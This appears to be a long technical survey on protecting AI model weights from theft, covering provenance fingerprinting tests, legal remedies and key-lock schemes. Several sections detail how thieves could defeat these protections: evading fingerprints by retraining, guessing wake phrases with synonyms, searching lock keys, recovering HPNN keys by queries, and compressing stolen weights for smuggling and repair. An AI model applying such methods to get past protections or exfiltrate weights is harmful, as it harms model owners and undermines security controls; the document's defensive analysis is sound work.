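Four rival tests did much worse than Stemma in the main trial, partly because of formatting. Base models continue raw text, while chat models usually receive their input inside a template. The rival tests performed close to chance when the owner's model was a base model and most suspects were chat models. When all models received raw text, the next-token test of Nikolić and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.965 for Stemma, but Stemma still caught more relatives at the 1% threshold.

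Neither team tested a thief who tries to evade detection. Stemma looks easy to evade in its published form, because its questions come from MMLU, an exam for language models whose questions and answers are public. A thief could train the stolen model on the correct answers until the telltale mistakes disappear. Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions instead.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the owner's training data as a fingerprint that is harder to remove. Language models retain recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. The test measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each of the owner's training examples, and checks whether it rises with the example's position in the training run. If the owner shuffled the data at random, an independent model can show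 this trend only by chance, even if it was trained on the same documents. The false-positive rate is therefore known exactly, which is rare for a black-box test.

The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. The three that were hardest to detect had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. In another experiment, the trace of an OLMo model's first pass through its data was still detectable after 2.3 trillion more tokens of training, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

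This test takes many queries because the correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1. The researchers used 100,000 tokens of queries for some models, 5 million for others and 256 million for the OLMo model just mentioned. A website's operator might well notice queries on this scale. The owner also needs accurate training records. Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used research model, matched the order of a different dataset from the one in its documentation, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. An owner whose records had a similar error could test a stolen copy and find no match.

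### Siblings, imitations and mixtures

Some innocent models resemble the owner's, and some illegitimate ones don't. The tests differ in which of these cases they get wrong.

**Two models trained on the same data** can look related when they aren't, and tests that compare answers are most at risk of this mistake. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of two medical models with the same specialism. Tests on the weights handle this case well. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts and compared them at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable among that many.

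**Two descendants of one open model.** If two companies fine-tune the same open model and one accuses the other of theft, the weights test will show an overwhelming match because it can't distinguish siblings from parent and child. Stemma also counts siblings as related. The accuser has to show that the suspect shares something with its model that the open model lacks. It can include the open model and its other descendants among the controls in the next-token test. It can also run the training-order test on its own fine-tuning data, since that test works for any phase of training in which the developer shuffled the examples, but a small fine-tuning set may leave too faint a trace.

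A model distilled from another, but trained from a random start, has none of the owner's weights, and Zhu and colleagues define it as independent. A negative result from their test therefore doesn't rule out distillation. DeepJudge and sample correlation do aim to detect distilled models, but only classifiers. With language models, developers often fine-tune an open model on a stronger model's answers. Zhang and colleagues label the result as a relative of the open model. Their benchmark includes a Mistral model trained on the output of a DeepSeek model, and Stemma is meant to recognise that it derives from Mistral. DeepSeek would need a different kind of evidence to show that its model's output was used.

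**A merged model.** Developers also build models by averaging or splicing the weights of others. The training-order test covered some averages of several fine-tuned versions of one base model, but a match there is unsurprising because the versions share an ancestor. For spliced models, comparing weights gives the most detail. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which parts of StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid model, probably came from Mistral-7B. They also identified which layers Meta probably kept when it cut Llama 3.1-8B down to a smaller model. Stemma's benchmark has a merged model in every family, but its overall error rates combine these with easier cases such as compressed copies.

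### False accusations

Stemma can check a suspect model in only 38 seconds, which makes mass screening tempting. Suppose an owner screens 10,000 unrelated models and ten stolen copies. At the published rates, including a 1% false-positive rate, the test would flag about 100 of the unrelated models and nine of the copies, so more than 90% of the accusations would be false. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn against using a score as the sole basis for enforcement.

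It makes sense to find suspects with an easy black-box test, then confirm them with a stricter one. If a court orders inspection of the weights based on matching behaviour and other evidence, the owner can run a test with a negligible false-positive rate. This approach also helps owners who planted a watermark in the weights but can't read it through a website.

A dishonest accuser could rig the training-order test by sorting documents by the probability the suspect model assigns them, then presenting the result as his own training order. The two would correlate perfectly. Owners should therefore deposit a dated commitment to their data order, as they would with a watermark key. The weights test is harder to rig, because anyone with both files can repeat it, but it doesn't show which model came first. Dated training logs and intermediate copies of the model can show that.

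### What an owner can do with a match

If somebody has posted the model online, the owner can send the hosting site a takedown request. These requests usually rely on copyright, but it is disputed whether copyright protects weights, since a training program produces them. Sites may still comply, but they can't recall copies already downloaded.

A trade-secret claim fits a break-in better. Broadly, the owner must show that the weights were secret, that they took reasonable steps to keep them secret, and that the defendant acquired or used them improperly. A fingerprint shows that the defendant has the model but not how they got it, so server logs may matter just as much. The owner cannot bring this claim over a model they have published.

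The owner of a published model can rely on its licence. Nikolić and colleagues describe a startup that downloads a company's model, fine-tunes it and claims to have trained its own from scratch, to escape the licence terms. Those terms may be modest, such as the requirement in Meta's Llama 3 licence that products using the model display "Built with Meta Llama 3". A fingerprint match would nearly prove the owner's case, because the startup's defence is that it never used the model. A contract claim doesn't work against someone who stole the weights without ever accepting the terms.

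Zhu and colleagues compared the weights of "miqu", a leaked Mistral model, with those of Llama 2-70B, an open model from Meta, and got a p-value too small for their software to represent. The same test gave 0.57 for Llama 2-70B and Meta's later Llama 3.1-70B, so it does not flag every pair of models of that size. Miqu therefore almost certainly descends from Llama 2. But Meta had licensed Llama 2 for others to adapt, so the match is not evidence that Mistral did anything wrong.

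## Models that work only with a secret key

The simplest way to make a stolen weights file useless is to encrypt it. But AprilPyone and Kiya (2021) point out in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* that an authorised user has to decrypt the whole model before running it, after which it is as easy to steal as any other. Software that requires a product key has a similar weakness. The program checks the key once, and Alam and Mukhopadhyay note that anyone who passes or bypasses the check finds the working model in memory.

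A key lock makes every prediction depend on the key, so a thief has no separate key check to bypass. Researchers have tied the key to the weights, to the data passing through the network, and to a secret pattern in the user's question.

### Locking each weight

Deep-Lock, the scheme of Alam and Mukhopadhyay, encrypts the weights of a finished model one at a time. The owner picks a master key. A key schedule, which is a procedure for stretching one key into many, derives a separate key kᵢ for each weight wᵢ. The method combines the two with XOR (⊕), an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. It then looks up the result in a substitution table S, which replaces each possible byte with another:

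locking: wᵢ′ = S[wᵢ ⊕ kᵢ]

unlocking: wᵢ = S⁻¹[wᵢ′] ⊕ kᵢ

In the experiments, the table and the key schedule come from AES, the standard cipher for files.

For example, an 8-bit weight of 53 is 00110101 in binary. XORing it with the key 01100110 gives 01010011. The AES table replaces this with 11101101, which is −19 in the usual notation for signed numbers, so the locked file contains −19 instead of 53. To unlock it, the user looks up −19 in the reverse table, gets 01010011 back, and XORs that with the key to recover 53. With the wrong key 10100001, the same steps give 11110010, or −14.

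A wrong key can also produce nearly the right weight. The key 01100111 differs from the right one in a single bit and turns the locked weight into 52. Unlocking applies the key after the table lookup, so the result differs from the true weight in exactly the bits where the two keys differ. The key schedule must therefore turn a small error in the master key into thorough changes in the derived keys. It must also be hard to reverse. A thief who knows some of the original weights, perhaps because the owner adapted an open model and left a few layers unchanged, can calculate the keys for those weights. The AES schedule was not designed to stop him from using those keys to recover the master key.

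Alam and Mukhopadhyay tested three small image classifiers, the largest with 1.25 million weights. The classifiers were as accurate as before with the right key, but their average accuracy across 100 random wrong keys was no better than guessing. Unlocking hardly slowed the two simpler models but slowed the third more noticeably. The researchers expect dedicated hardware to reduce the delay.

Unlocking could add substantial computation for a language model. The model normally performs about two operations per weight for each token, and unlocking adds a lookup and an XOR, plus the work of deriving the keys. A system that unlocked the weights again for every token would do at least twice as much work, although it could share each unlocking among many users by processing their questions together.

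### Scrambling what the network sees

Another approach leaves the weights readable but trains the network on scrambled data. In AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, the owner cuts each training picture into square blocks and shuffles the numbers in every block into the same secret order. Authorised users shuffle their pictures the same way before submitting them. A 2×2-pixel block contains 12 numbers, three colour values per pixel, which can be ordered in 12! (about 479 million) ways. For a 4×4 block, which contains 48 numbers, there are 48! (about 10⁶¹) orders.

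An unprotected network correctly sorted 95.45% of the test pictures into ten classes. With 2×2 blocks, the locked network reached 94.70% with the right key and 25.84% with a wrong one. With 8×8 blocks, it reached 86.98% with the right key and 14.98% with a wrong one. Larger blocks therefore protect the model better but make it less accurate for paying customers.

In their follow-up paper, *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, MaungMaung and Kiya (2021) added two other ways to scramble a block, which invert or encrypt the brightness values at secret positions. On ImageNet, a collection of pictures in 1,000 classes, all three methods with 4×4 blocks kept accuracy with the key within 1.6 percentage points of the unprotected network's 73.70%. Without the key, inversion and encryption brought accuracy below 1%. Shuffling was much weaker, and the network still recognised 33%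 of ordinary pictures.

More possible keys did not always make the lock safer. Inversion with 16×16 blocks has 2⁷⁶⁸ keys, but on the ten-class pictures the network still scored 88.27% with wrong keys and 92.68% with the right one. It had presumably learned to recognise objects regardless of which pixels were inverted.

Scrambling a picture takes almost no time. MaungMaung and Kiya compare this with an older method called passports, which adds layers whose settings come from secret pictures. The designers of passports report that the method slows training by 15–30% and running the model by 10%.

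In the feature-map paper, AprilPyone and Kiya move the shuffling inside the network. Each layer of an image network produces feature maps, grids of numbers recording where in the picture certain patterns occur. They shuffle the maps of one layer in a secret order during both training and use. Their five test networks, each with the shuffle at a different depth, reached 94.8–95.4% accuracy with the right key and about 10% with wrong ones. Pixel shuffling gave lower accuracy with the right key and higher accuracy with wrong ones.

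All these networks learn their key during training, so the owner cannot easily change it. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) notes that when the key is embedded in the training data, each new key requires another round of training. Replacing a leaked key or giving every customer a different one is therefore expensive.

### Secret patterns and phrases

The backdoor watermarks described earlier make a model misbehave when it receives a secret input. A trigger lock reverses this, so the model works properly only when the input contains the secret.

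Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*, add a small pattern of bright pixels to half of the training pictures and keep their correct labels. The other half get no pattern and wrong labels. Their method, M-LOCK, chooses the wrong label in one of three ways: always the same one, the one after the correct label in the list, or a random one. On a standard ten-class set, the locked models classified about 90% of pictures correctly with the pattern, matching an unprotected model. Without the pattern, accuracy was about 10% for a fixed wrong label, 8–9% for random labels and 1–1.5% for the next label in the list.

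The lock with the lowest accuracy without the key is probably the weakest of these. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so a model that is right only 1% of the time must still be able to classify the pictures. It has learned to output the label after the correct one, and a thief who notices this can recover the correct label by subtracting one.

M-LOCK worked less well on German traffic signs, which have more than 40 classes. Training the model with a fixed wrong label for signs without the pattern kept accuracy on those signs to 5–6%, but accuracy for authorised users fell 7–12 percentage points below the unprotected model's 98.21%. Random labels reduced authorised users' accuracy by only about two points, but the model still classified 46–49% of signs correctly without the pattern. Ren and colleagues write that all their locked models misclassified over 90% of signs without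 the pattern, but their random-label results contradict this.

*ModelLock* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed pattern with a style. The owner uses an image-editing model to redraw 95% of the training pictures according to a secret instruction such as "with oil pastel". The owner leaves the other 5% unedited and gives them a wrong label. To use the locked model, a customer has to edit each picture with the same instruction, editing model and settings. Averaged over four networks and five sets of pictures, accuracy was about 92% with the edit and 6% without it, against 94% for unprotected networks.

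Object detectors lost more accuracy. One detector's precision score fell from 0.438 to 0.388 even with the key. The lock only partly disabled a model that reads chest X-rays. Without the key, its AUC fell from about 0.84 to between 0.62 and 0.70, which is still better than guessing. The editing also takes a lot of computation, because each picture has to pass through five steps of an image generator much larger than the classifiers it protects.

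Sutton and colleagues build a lock from their stain, the detector neuron that responds to one specially constructed picture. They shrink this picture to a small patch that the user pastes into a corner of each image. They also replace the last layer's bias, a list with one number per class, with random values that spoil the model's answers. When the neuron detects the patch, it sends a signal through the network that cancels the random values and restores the original bias.

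Like the stain, the lock needs no training or data, and it adds little computation. The detector becomes unreliable if it is placed too early in the network, and if it is placed too late, the patch has to be so large that it hides part of the picture. Sutton and colleagues report that unlocked models performed close to the originals in all cases.

### Tests on language models

Large language models are hard to lock because they tolerate a lot of damage. In *LLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite a finding that removing a quarter of the layers of Llama 2-13B only slightly reduced its performance. They also found that an older lock, which flips the signs of selected neurons, barely affected most of the models they tested.

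LLA targets the few neurons that matter most. A language model depends heavily on some abnormally large internal values, and LLA finds the neurons that produce them in one of the model's early blocks. It then mixes these neurons' outputs to spread their importance evenly, because otherwise a thief would only have to fix a few critical neurons. Finally, it puts the weights that receive these outputs into a secret order, so the outputs reach the wrong weights unless a chip that holds the key shuffles the outputs to match.

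Li and colleagues locked four models, each with 4 to 8 billion weights, without retraining them. Random wrong keys made all four unusable. With a 7,168-bit key, the lock added less than 0.1% to the computation.

Su, Gao and colleagues (2025) use a wake phrase as the key in *Identity Lock*. They fine-tune a model on a set of prompts, 90% of which begin with "Hey! SylphicMind!" and are paired with normal answers. The other 10% lack the phrase and are paired with the answer "Sorry, I don't know." They tested the method on six open models with 6 to 13 billion weights and on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

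Without the phrase, the open models answered less than 5% of questions in most tests, though one answered 14%. The paper defines this "pass rate" as the share of correct answers, but its unprotected models score 100% while getting many questions wrong, so the figure must count every answer that isn't a refusal. With the phrase, accuracy usually stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, but in one test it fell from 51% to 36% for Mistral's model. GPT-4o mini refused 99% of multiple-choice questions without the phrase, but answered 19% of medical questions in a dialogue test.

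Su and colleagues designed their lock for a company whose access key leaks. Their attacker can only send questions and does not have the weights, so the results provide little evidence about theft of the weights. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) combines secret transformations of a language model's internal values with training that makes the model give a dummy response when the key is missing.

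All the language models in the LLA and wake-phrase tests date from 2024 or earlier. No one appears to have published a test of a key lock on a current frontier model. Li and colleagues expect their method to work better on larger models, which have more of the abnormally large values, but have not shown this.

### Does a lock make stolen weights worthless?

The argument that it does has four premises:

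1. The thief does not get the key along with the weights.
2. He cannot work out the key, or a good substitute, from the weights and the model's answers.
3. The unlocked values never sit in memory that he can read.
4. The locked weights give him no useful starting point for training.

If all four are true, getting past the lock costs the thief about as much as building a new model, as the cost inequality requires. If any is false, it may cost far less.

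**Stealing the key.** The key must be available wherever the model runs. In the schemes of AprilPyone and Kiya, for example, the service provider stores it. An intruder who can copy the weights from a server may well be able to copy the key too.

Trigger locks are even more exposed, because every authorised request contains the secret. One picture from a customer is enough to reveal M-LOCK's pattern, and a log of prompts reveals a wake phrase. *Locket* (2025), a method for locking individual abilities of a language model, uses no secret credentials, so there are none to steal or pass on. The other locks work only if the thief has the model but not the key. This is most plausible if he took the file from a backup or intercepted a download, or if the key is in a chip that he can't open.

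A locked neural network can work almost as well with a nearly correct key as with the right one, whereas a nearly correct key to a good cipher is useless. MaungMaung and Kiya found that swapping two elements of the right key for 8×8 pixel shuffling reduced accuracy by only 0.31 percentage points on average. A thief can therefore search for the key by starting with a random one, making small changes, and keeping those that improve accuracy on some labelled pictures of his own. For 4×4 shuffling, one round of this search tries 1,128 swaps, whereas trying every possible key would mean testing about 10⁶¹.

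The two 2021 papers tried such searches on their own locks. These are some of the results on the ten-class pictures, where an unprotected network scores 95.45%:

| Lock | Source | Right key | Random wrong keys | Key found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling, 4×4 blocks | MaungMaung and Kiya | 92.58% | 20.23% | 25.66% |
| Encryption of some pixels, 4×4 blocks | MaungMaung and Kiya | 92.29% | 18.38% | 80.97% |
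| Feature shuffling after the first layer | AprilPyone and Kiya | 94.83% | 10.74% | 20.17% |
| Feature shuffling after the last group of layers | AprilPyone and Kiya | 95.21% | 11.36% | 89.30% |

Accuracy with random wrong keys does not predict which locks survive the search. MaungMaung and Kiya explain that encrypted pixels contain almost no information, so the network relies on the unencrypted ones, and the search gets a clear signal when it finds where those are. The weakest lock in the table has 2048! possible keys, by far the most. It is probably weak because little more than an averaging step and one final layer come after the shuffle, so each number returned to its proper place helps on its own.

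People also choose keys that others can guess. Gao and colleagues tested a thief who knows ModelLock's editing model and settings but not the instruction. With guessed instructions, the locked model averaged 63% accuracy on pictures of pets, compared with about 92% with the right one. When the thief also had ten edited pictures and asked GPT-4V to suggest the instruction, accuracy reached 68%. Using a secret add-on to the editing model reduced accuracy to 6% with guessed instructions and 37% with GPT-4V's help. But Gao and colleagues suggest downloading the add-on from a public site, where a thief could try the popular ones.

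Synonyms can unlock a model that is meant to answer only questions that begin with a secret wake phrase. A language model locked with the word "Vivid" also answered almost every question that began with "Bright", "Lively" or "Vibrant". Invented names were safer, but "EtherealMind" still unlocked a model whose wake phrase was "SylphicMind".

Sutton and colleagues' lock has a different weakness. The owner computes the patch from the detector's weights, which are in the stolen file, so a thief who finds the detector could in principle compute it too. The lock therefore depends on hiding the detector, which goes against Kerckhoffs's principle. Sutton and colleagues suggest adding small random changes to the weights and using several detectors, but leave the details to others.

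LLA has faced the most demanding attacks. Li and colleagues let the thief query a working copy of the model, compare it with the locked one, and search for the key with the kind of optimisation used to train networks. When their scheme used sign flips instead of shuffling, the search recovered the entire key for one model. With shuffling, it returned at most 86% of 256 protected neurons to their places, and at most 38% of 8,192. But they limited each attempt to two hours on a workstation with one graphics card, and a thief who would otherwise have to pay millions for a model can afford to search for much longer.

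Someone who controls the machine running a Deep-Lock model could copy the decrypted weights while the machine calculates an answer. The unlocking procedure decrypts all the weights for every query, so the decrypted values must exist somewhere in the machine during the calculation. Alam and Mukhopadhyay say that Deep-Lock never leaves the unlocked model in memory, but deleting the values after each answer only shortens the time in which they can be copied.

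Scrambling and trigger locks avoid this problem because they never convert the weights into an unlocked form. But the machine that scrambles the inputs holds the secret order in memory, which is just as useful to an intruder. LLA keeps the key in the chip and assumes that the thief can neither read the key nor run an unauthorised model on that chip.

This makes it harder to see what a key lock adds to ordinary encryption. If a thief copies the file from storage but can't access the running machine, a standard cipher protects the model better than any of these locks, because a nearly correct key decrypts nothing. If he can read the machine's memory, both encryption and most key locks fail. Key locks have the clearest advantage when the hardware can hide the key but is too small or slow to protect the whole model.

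Encryption also has an advantage on the fourth premise, because an encrypted file is no help in training a new model, while a locked network may still contain much of what the original learned.

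## Can a thief with part of the training data restore the model?

A thief without the key to a locked model may still be able to restore it by training the locked weights on whatever data he has. If this costs little and recovers most of the original performance, the lock only delays him.

Researchers test this by trying to restore a model themselves with part of its training data. Most published tests on key locks use small image classifiers and usually don't measure whether the stolen weights helped.

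### The fine-tuning test

A complete fine-tuning test has four steps:

1. The researchers train and lock a model, then measure its performance with the right key (the original value) and without it (the locked value).
2. They give a mock thief the locked weights and a share of the training data, often 10%.
3. The mock thief fine-tunes the locked weights on this data, and the researchers measure the result on examples that neither side has trained on (the fine-tuned value).
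4. They train a new network of the same design on the same share of data, starting from random weights (the from-scratch baseline).

The baseline shows what the thief's data is worth on its own. The fine-tuned model may do well only because 10% of the data is enough to train a decent model, in which case the theft gained him nothing. A simple ratio separates the two contributions:

recovered share = (fine-tuned − from scratch) / (original − from scratch)

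The share recovered is the advantage the thief gets from the locked copy divided by the advantage an unlocked copy would give him, both measured against a fresh network trained on his data. This ratio is a reading aid and not a standard measure in the field. Suppose the original model scores 92, the fresh network scores 70, and the locked copy scores 80 after fine-tuning. The thief has recovered 10 of 22 points, or 45%. If the fresh network had scored 79, the same fine-tuned score would be a recovery of 1 point in 13, or 8%.

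The formula does not include the locked model's accuracy. A lock that reduces accuracy to 10% may be just as easy to undo as one that reduces it to 60%, even though it looks more impressive. The ratio can be negative, which means the locked weights were a worse starting point than random ones. A sensible thief would then discard them and train from scratch, so the best a lock can achieve is a recovered share of zero.

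When the thief has a lot of data, the recovered share becomes unreliable, because the from-scratch baseline is then almost as accurate as the original. On 10,000 test pictures, an accuracy of around 90% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. If the original beats the baseline by only half a point, chance alone could move the recovered share from near 0% to near 100%.

The ratio also ignores cost, so a full test reports how much computation each of the two training runs took.

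### Results on image classifiers

*Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) introduced an early key lock called HPNN (Hardware Protected Neural Network). A key stored in a chip determines which neurons have their signs flipped, and the owner can publish the locked weights because they only work properly on that chip. Unauthorised use lowered accuracy by 73 to 80 percentage points. The paper also described HPNN as robust against fine-tuning, but Alam and Mukhopadhyay, who designed the rival Deep-Lock, cite results from the same work in which a thief with 10% of the training data could bring an HPNN model to 82.43% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and 78.53% on CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures). Both sets have ten classes.

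In *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection*, Pan, Dong and colleagues (2022) tied the key to tiny manufacturing differences between chips, so that a model encrypted for one device doesn't run on another. Their method moves the weights to secret positions and changes the weights' values. They tested it on a network of fully connected layers, a small convolutional network (the usual type for pictures) and VGG-16, a larger convolutional network.

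MaungMaung and Kiya test an attack in which a thief retrains a network that expects scrambled images. The thief knows the type of scrambling and the block size but not the key, so he makes up his own key and trains the network to accept it.

The table lists the main results. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Lock | Source | Pictures | Thief's share of the data | Original accuracy | After fine-tuning |
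|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPNN | Cited by Alam and Mukhopadhyay | Fashion-MNIST | 10% | — | 82.43% |
| HPNN | Cited by Alam and Mukhopadhyay | CIFAR-10 | 10% | — | 78.53% |
| Deep-Lock | Alam and Mukhopadhyay | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 10% | — | No better than guessing |
| Pixel shuffling, 4×4 blocks | MaungMaung and Kiya | CIFAR-10 | 0.2% (100 pictures) | 92.58% | 12.69% |
| Same | Same | CIFAR-10 | 1% (500) | 92.58% | 38.33% |
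| Same | Same | CIFAR-10 | 2% (1,000) | 92.58% | 46.73% |
| Same | Same | CIFAR-10 | 20% (10,000) | 92.58% | 86.31% |
| Same | Same | CIFAR-100 | 20% (10,000) | 72.05% | 58.99% |
| Chip-bound, all layers, convolutional network | Pan and colleagues | MNIST | 10% | 99.32% | 96.02% |
| Same | Same | Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 91.57% | 80.06% |
| Chip-bound, all layers, plain network | Same | MNIST | 10% | 98.49% | 88.13% |
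| Same | Same | Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 89.64% | 59.17% |
| Chip-bound, all layers, VGG-16 | Same | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 93.59% | 14.71% |
| Same | Same | CIFAR-100 | 1% | 70.75% | 1.87% |

MaungMaung and Kiya call their locks robust because the fine-tuned models were less accurate than the model used with the correct key. But a network trained from scratch on a fifth of the data would normally be less accurate too. They don't report how such a network performs, and neither do Pan and colleagues or Alam and Mukhopadhyay.

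How much the thief recovered depends on a missing number, the accuracy of a fresh network trained on the same pictures. With 10,000 pictures, the pixel-shuffled network recovered to 86.31% accuracy, compared with 92.58% for the right key. If a fresh network would reach 70%, the thief recovered 72% of the right key's advantage over it. If it would reach 80%, he recovered half, and if it would reach 85%, only 17%. These three baselines are hypothetical, though none seems unreasonable.

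HPNN's high scores may therefore be less damaging than Alam and Mukhopadhyay suggest. Pan and colleagues' convolutional network, with every layer encrypted, reached 80.06% on Fashion-MNIST with the same share of the training data. If the encryption hid the original weights well, nearly all of that accuracy came from the thief's images. HPNN's 82.43% is only 2.4 points higher, although the two networks were probably not identical.

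HPNN's designers found that fine-tuning from a random wrong key took more computation than training a new model, according to Li, Zhao and colleagues in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*. This is the right kind of comparison, and it favours the lock, but it only covers a thief who starts from a random key and fine-tunes. HPNN later failed against a thief who used a different approach.

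### Deep-Lock's thief who never beats chance

Alam and Mukhopadhyay simulated a skilled, well-equipped thief, who never did better than random guessing with any of the three models. They conclude that Deep-Lock is robust against fine-tuning.

The result can't be a real limit on the thief, because he can delete the locked weights and train a new network. On Fashion-MNIST, 10% of the data is 6,000 labelled pictures, and a fresh network trained on that many will do far better than chance. Pan and colleagues' thief reached 80% accuracy with 6,000 pictures, even starting from encrypted weights. A thief with machines and expertise who ends up at 10% accuracy has made a mistake in training.

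The mistake was probably starting training from weights of the wrong size. Deep-Lock replaces the bits of each weight with what look like random bits. If the weights were ordinary 32-bit numbers, eight of those bits would set the scale, so the locked values would range in size from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸. About one in 256 would not be a finite number, or about 340 of the 86,166 weights in the smallest model. A few such values are enough to turn a network's outputs into errors, and training then can't begin. 8-bit weights would cause a similar but milder problem. Trained weights cluster around zero, while the locked ones would be spread evenly over the whole range, and training from very large weights is often unstable.

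Deep-Lock may still be strong. If its encryption hides the weights as well as a good cipher does, the locked file doesn't help the thief, and his recovered share is zero. But a test would support this only if the fine-tuned model and the from-scratch model reached about the same accuracy, well above chance.

Pan and colleagues' method also produces oversized weights. In each round, it either adds a number below 0.5 to a weight or subtracts one between 0.5 and 1. If these numbers are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the typical change is about 0.58, whereas standard random starting weights for the larger layers of their convolutional network would be around 0.04 to 0.08. The oversized weights may be why more rounds of encryption lowered the thief's accuracy in their tests, although one thorough round should hide everything. They would also help explain the plain network's 59.17% accuracy on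 Fashion-MNIST, which is very low for a network trained on 6,000 pictures of clothes. The thief could have shrunk the weights, or replaced them with random ones, before training.

### How hard the mock thieves tried

In the pixel-shuffling results, the rise from 12.69% to 86.31% combines the effects of more data and more training, because MaungMaung and Kiya trained for 30 passes through the thief's data, whatever its size. If they kept their usual batches of up to 128 pictures, 100 pictures fit in one batch, so the thief adjusted the weights only 30 times. He adjusted them 240 times with 1,000 pictures and about 2,400 times with 10,000. The owner's own training took about 78,000 adjustments. The results therefore don't establish that a thief with 100 pictures can do almost nothing, since he could train for longer even with a single graphics card.

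The thief in this test also made his task harder by scrambling his training pictures with a made-up key. Scrambling lowers accuracy somewhat even with the right key. He could have trained the network on unscrambled pictures, which are what he wants it to recognise.

A more serious omission is that MaungMaung and Kiya never tested key search and fine-tuning together. Their key search alone raised accuracy to 80.97% against the lock that encrypts some of the pixels, without changing any weights. Fine-tuning the same locked model on 1,000 pictures with a random key gave 40.52%. A competent thief would search for a key first, then fine-tune with it.

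A comparison within Pan and colleagues' results also suggests that the thief's training was weak. In some tests they encrypted only the last layer of the convolutional network, which has 1,290 of its roughly 241,500 weights. The thief then had four intact layers that already turned a picture of a digit into useful features, and only had to retrain the last layer. With 10% of MNIST, or 6,000 digits, he reached 96.04% accuracy, compared with 96.02% when every layer was encrypted. That many digits should have been enough to get close to the original 99.32%, and the intact layers should have been a large advantage. They made almost no difference, probably more because of how the thief trained than because of the lock.

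MaungMaung and Kiya ran one experiment with a useful comparison, in which the thief adapts the stolen model to a different task. They took networks trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them for 25 passes on CIFAR-10:

| Stolen network | Only the last layer retrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 72.85% | 90.60% |
| Pixel shuffling | 44.14% | 83.46% |
| Brightness inversion | 36.70% | 83.52% |
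| Encryption of some pixels | 52.29% | 86.18% |
| All three combined | 26.47% | 71.10% |

The unprotected row shows how well the thief would have done without a lock. The locks clearly made the stolen network less useful, and the combined lock lowered his accuracy by almost 20 points. But the same researchers trained a fresh, unprotected network on all of CIFAR-10 to 95.45% accuracy, higher than any figure in the table, using 200 passes instead of 25. If the thief had all of CIFAR-10, as he apparently did here, even an unlocked CIFAR-100 model would have saved him time but not given him a better classifier.

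In many locked networks, the early layers respond to an unauthorised picture much as they would to an authorised one, and only the late layers spoil the answer. Fine-tuning then hardly needs to change the early layers. Some later designs leave the thief less to reuse by training the early layers to behave like untrained ones too, unless the input carries the key. In tests with 5% to 20% of the training data, image classifiers of this kind recovered less accuracy than classifiers whose training had shaped only the final answers. They improved as the thief's share of the data grew, but even at 20% they stayed well below the unprotected models. A network trained from scratch on 20% of the data would probably fall short too, so these tests also need that comparison as a baseline.

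### A thief who skips retraining

A thief may have a better option than retraining. Li and colleagues considered a customer who has bought a working HPNN chip and can download the locked weights. He can't read the key from the chip, but he can send the chip any input and observe the output. Unlike the thief in the HPNN tests, he needs no training data.

The attack exploits a common type of neuron, the ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In HPNN, one key bit per protected neuron decides whether that number is first multiplied by −1. For example, a hypothetical neuron that computes 2x − 6 from a single input x gets exactly zero at x = 3. It switches on just above 3 if the key leaves the sign alone, and just below 3 if the key flips it. The thief knows the weights, so he can calculate that 3 is the critical input. He then queries the chip at 2.9, 3 and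 3.1 to see on which side the output changes.

In a real network, many neurons change at once, so Li and colleagues calculate a direction in which to alter the input so that only one neuron in the layer changes. They work through the network layer by layer, because a layer's critical inputs depend on the key bits of earlier layers but not on its own. Each bit takes a handful of queries, so the effort grows with the number of bits. Guessing the whole key would take up to 2ⁿ attempts for n bits.

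A suitable direction doesn't always exist, for example when a layer has more neurons than an earlier one. To recover the remaining bits, Li and colleagues replace each unknown sign with an adjustable number between −1 and 1 and train these numbers until the copy's outputs match the chip's. A final procedure checks the recovered bits and corrects mistakes. Li and colleagues report that the attack was accurate and efficient on large networks, and conclude that HPNN and the variants they could foresee are insecure.

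The recovered key gives the thief the original model, not an approximation. Even a careful fine-tuning test would not reveal this weakness. The attack requires querying a working copy of the model, which a thief with only the stolen file cannot do but any paying customer can. Designers of trigger locks have begun to run comparable tests, in which the thief uses optimisation to construct an input that unlocks the model.

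### Repairing a damaged language model

Brown and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on a language model. They were studying how small a thief could make a stolen model before smuggling it out, if he was willing to repair it afterwards, rather than studying locks. The experiment includes both an original model and a random-weights baseline, so it has nearly everything a fine-tuning test needs.

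They divided the weights of Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, into small groups. For each group, they stored only the number of the most similar entry in a codebook, a short list of typical groups. They then did the same with the remaining error, up to four times. At 1.15 bits per weight instead of the usual 16, the model takes up about 216 megabytes instead of 3 gigabytes.

To repair the model, the researchers rebuilt approximate weights from the codebooks and trained them on a billion tokens, about 0.014% of the 7 trillion that Qwen's developers used. The text came from RedPajama and Magpie, which anyone can download, so the thief didn't need any of the owner's training data.

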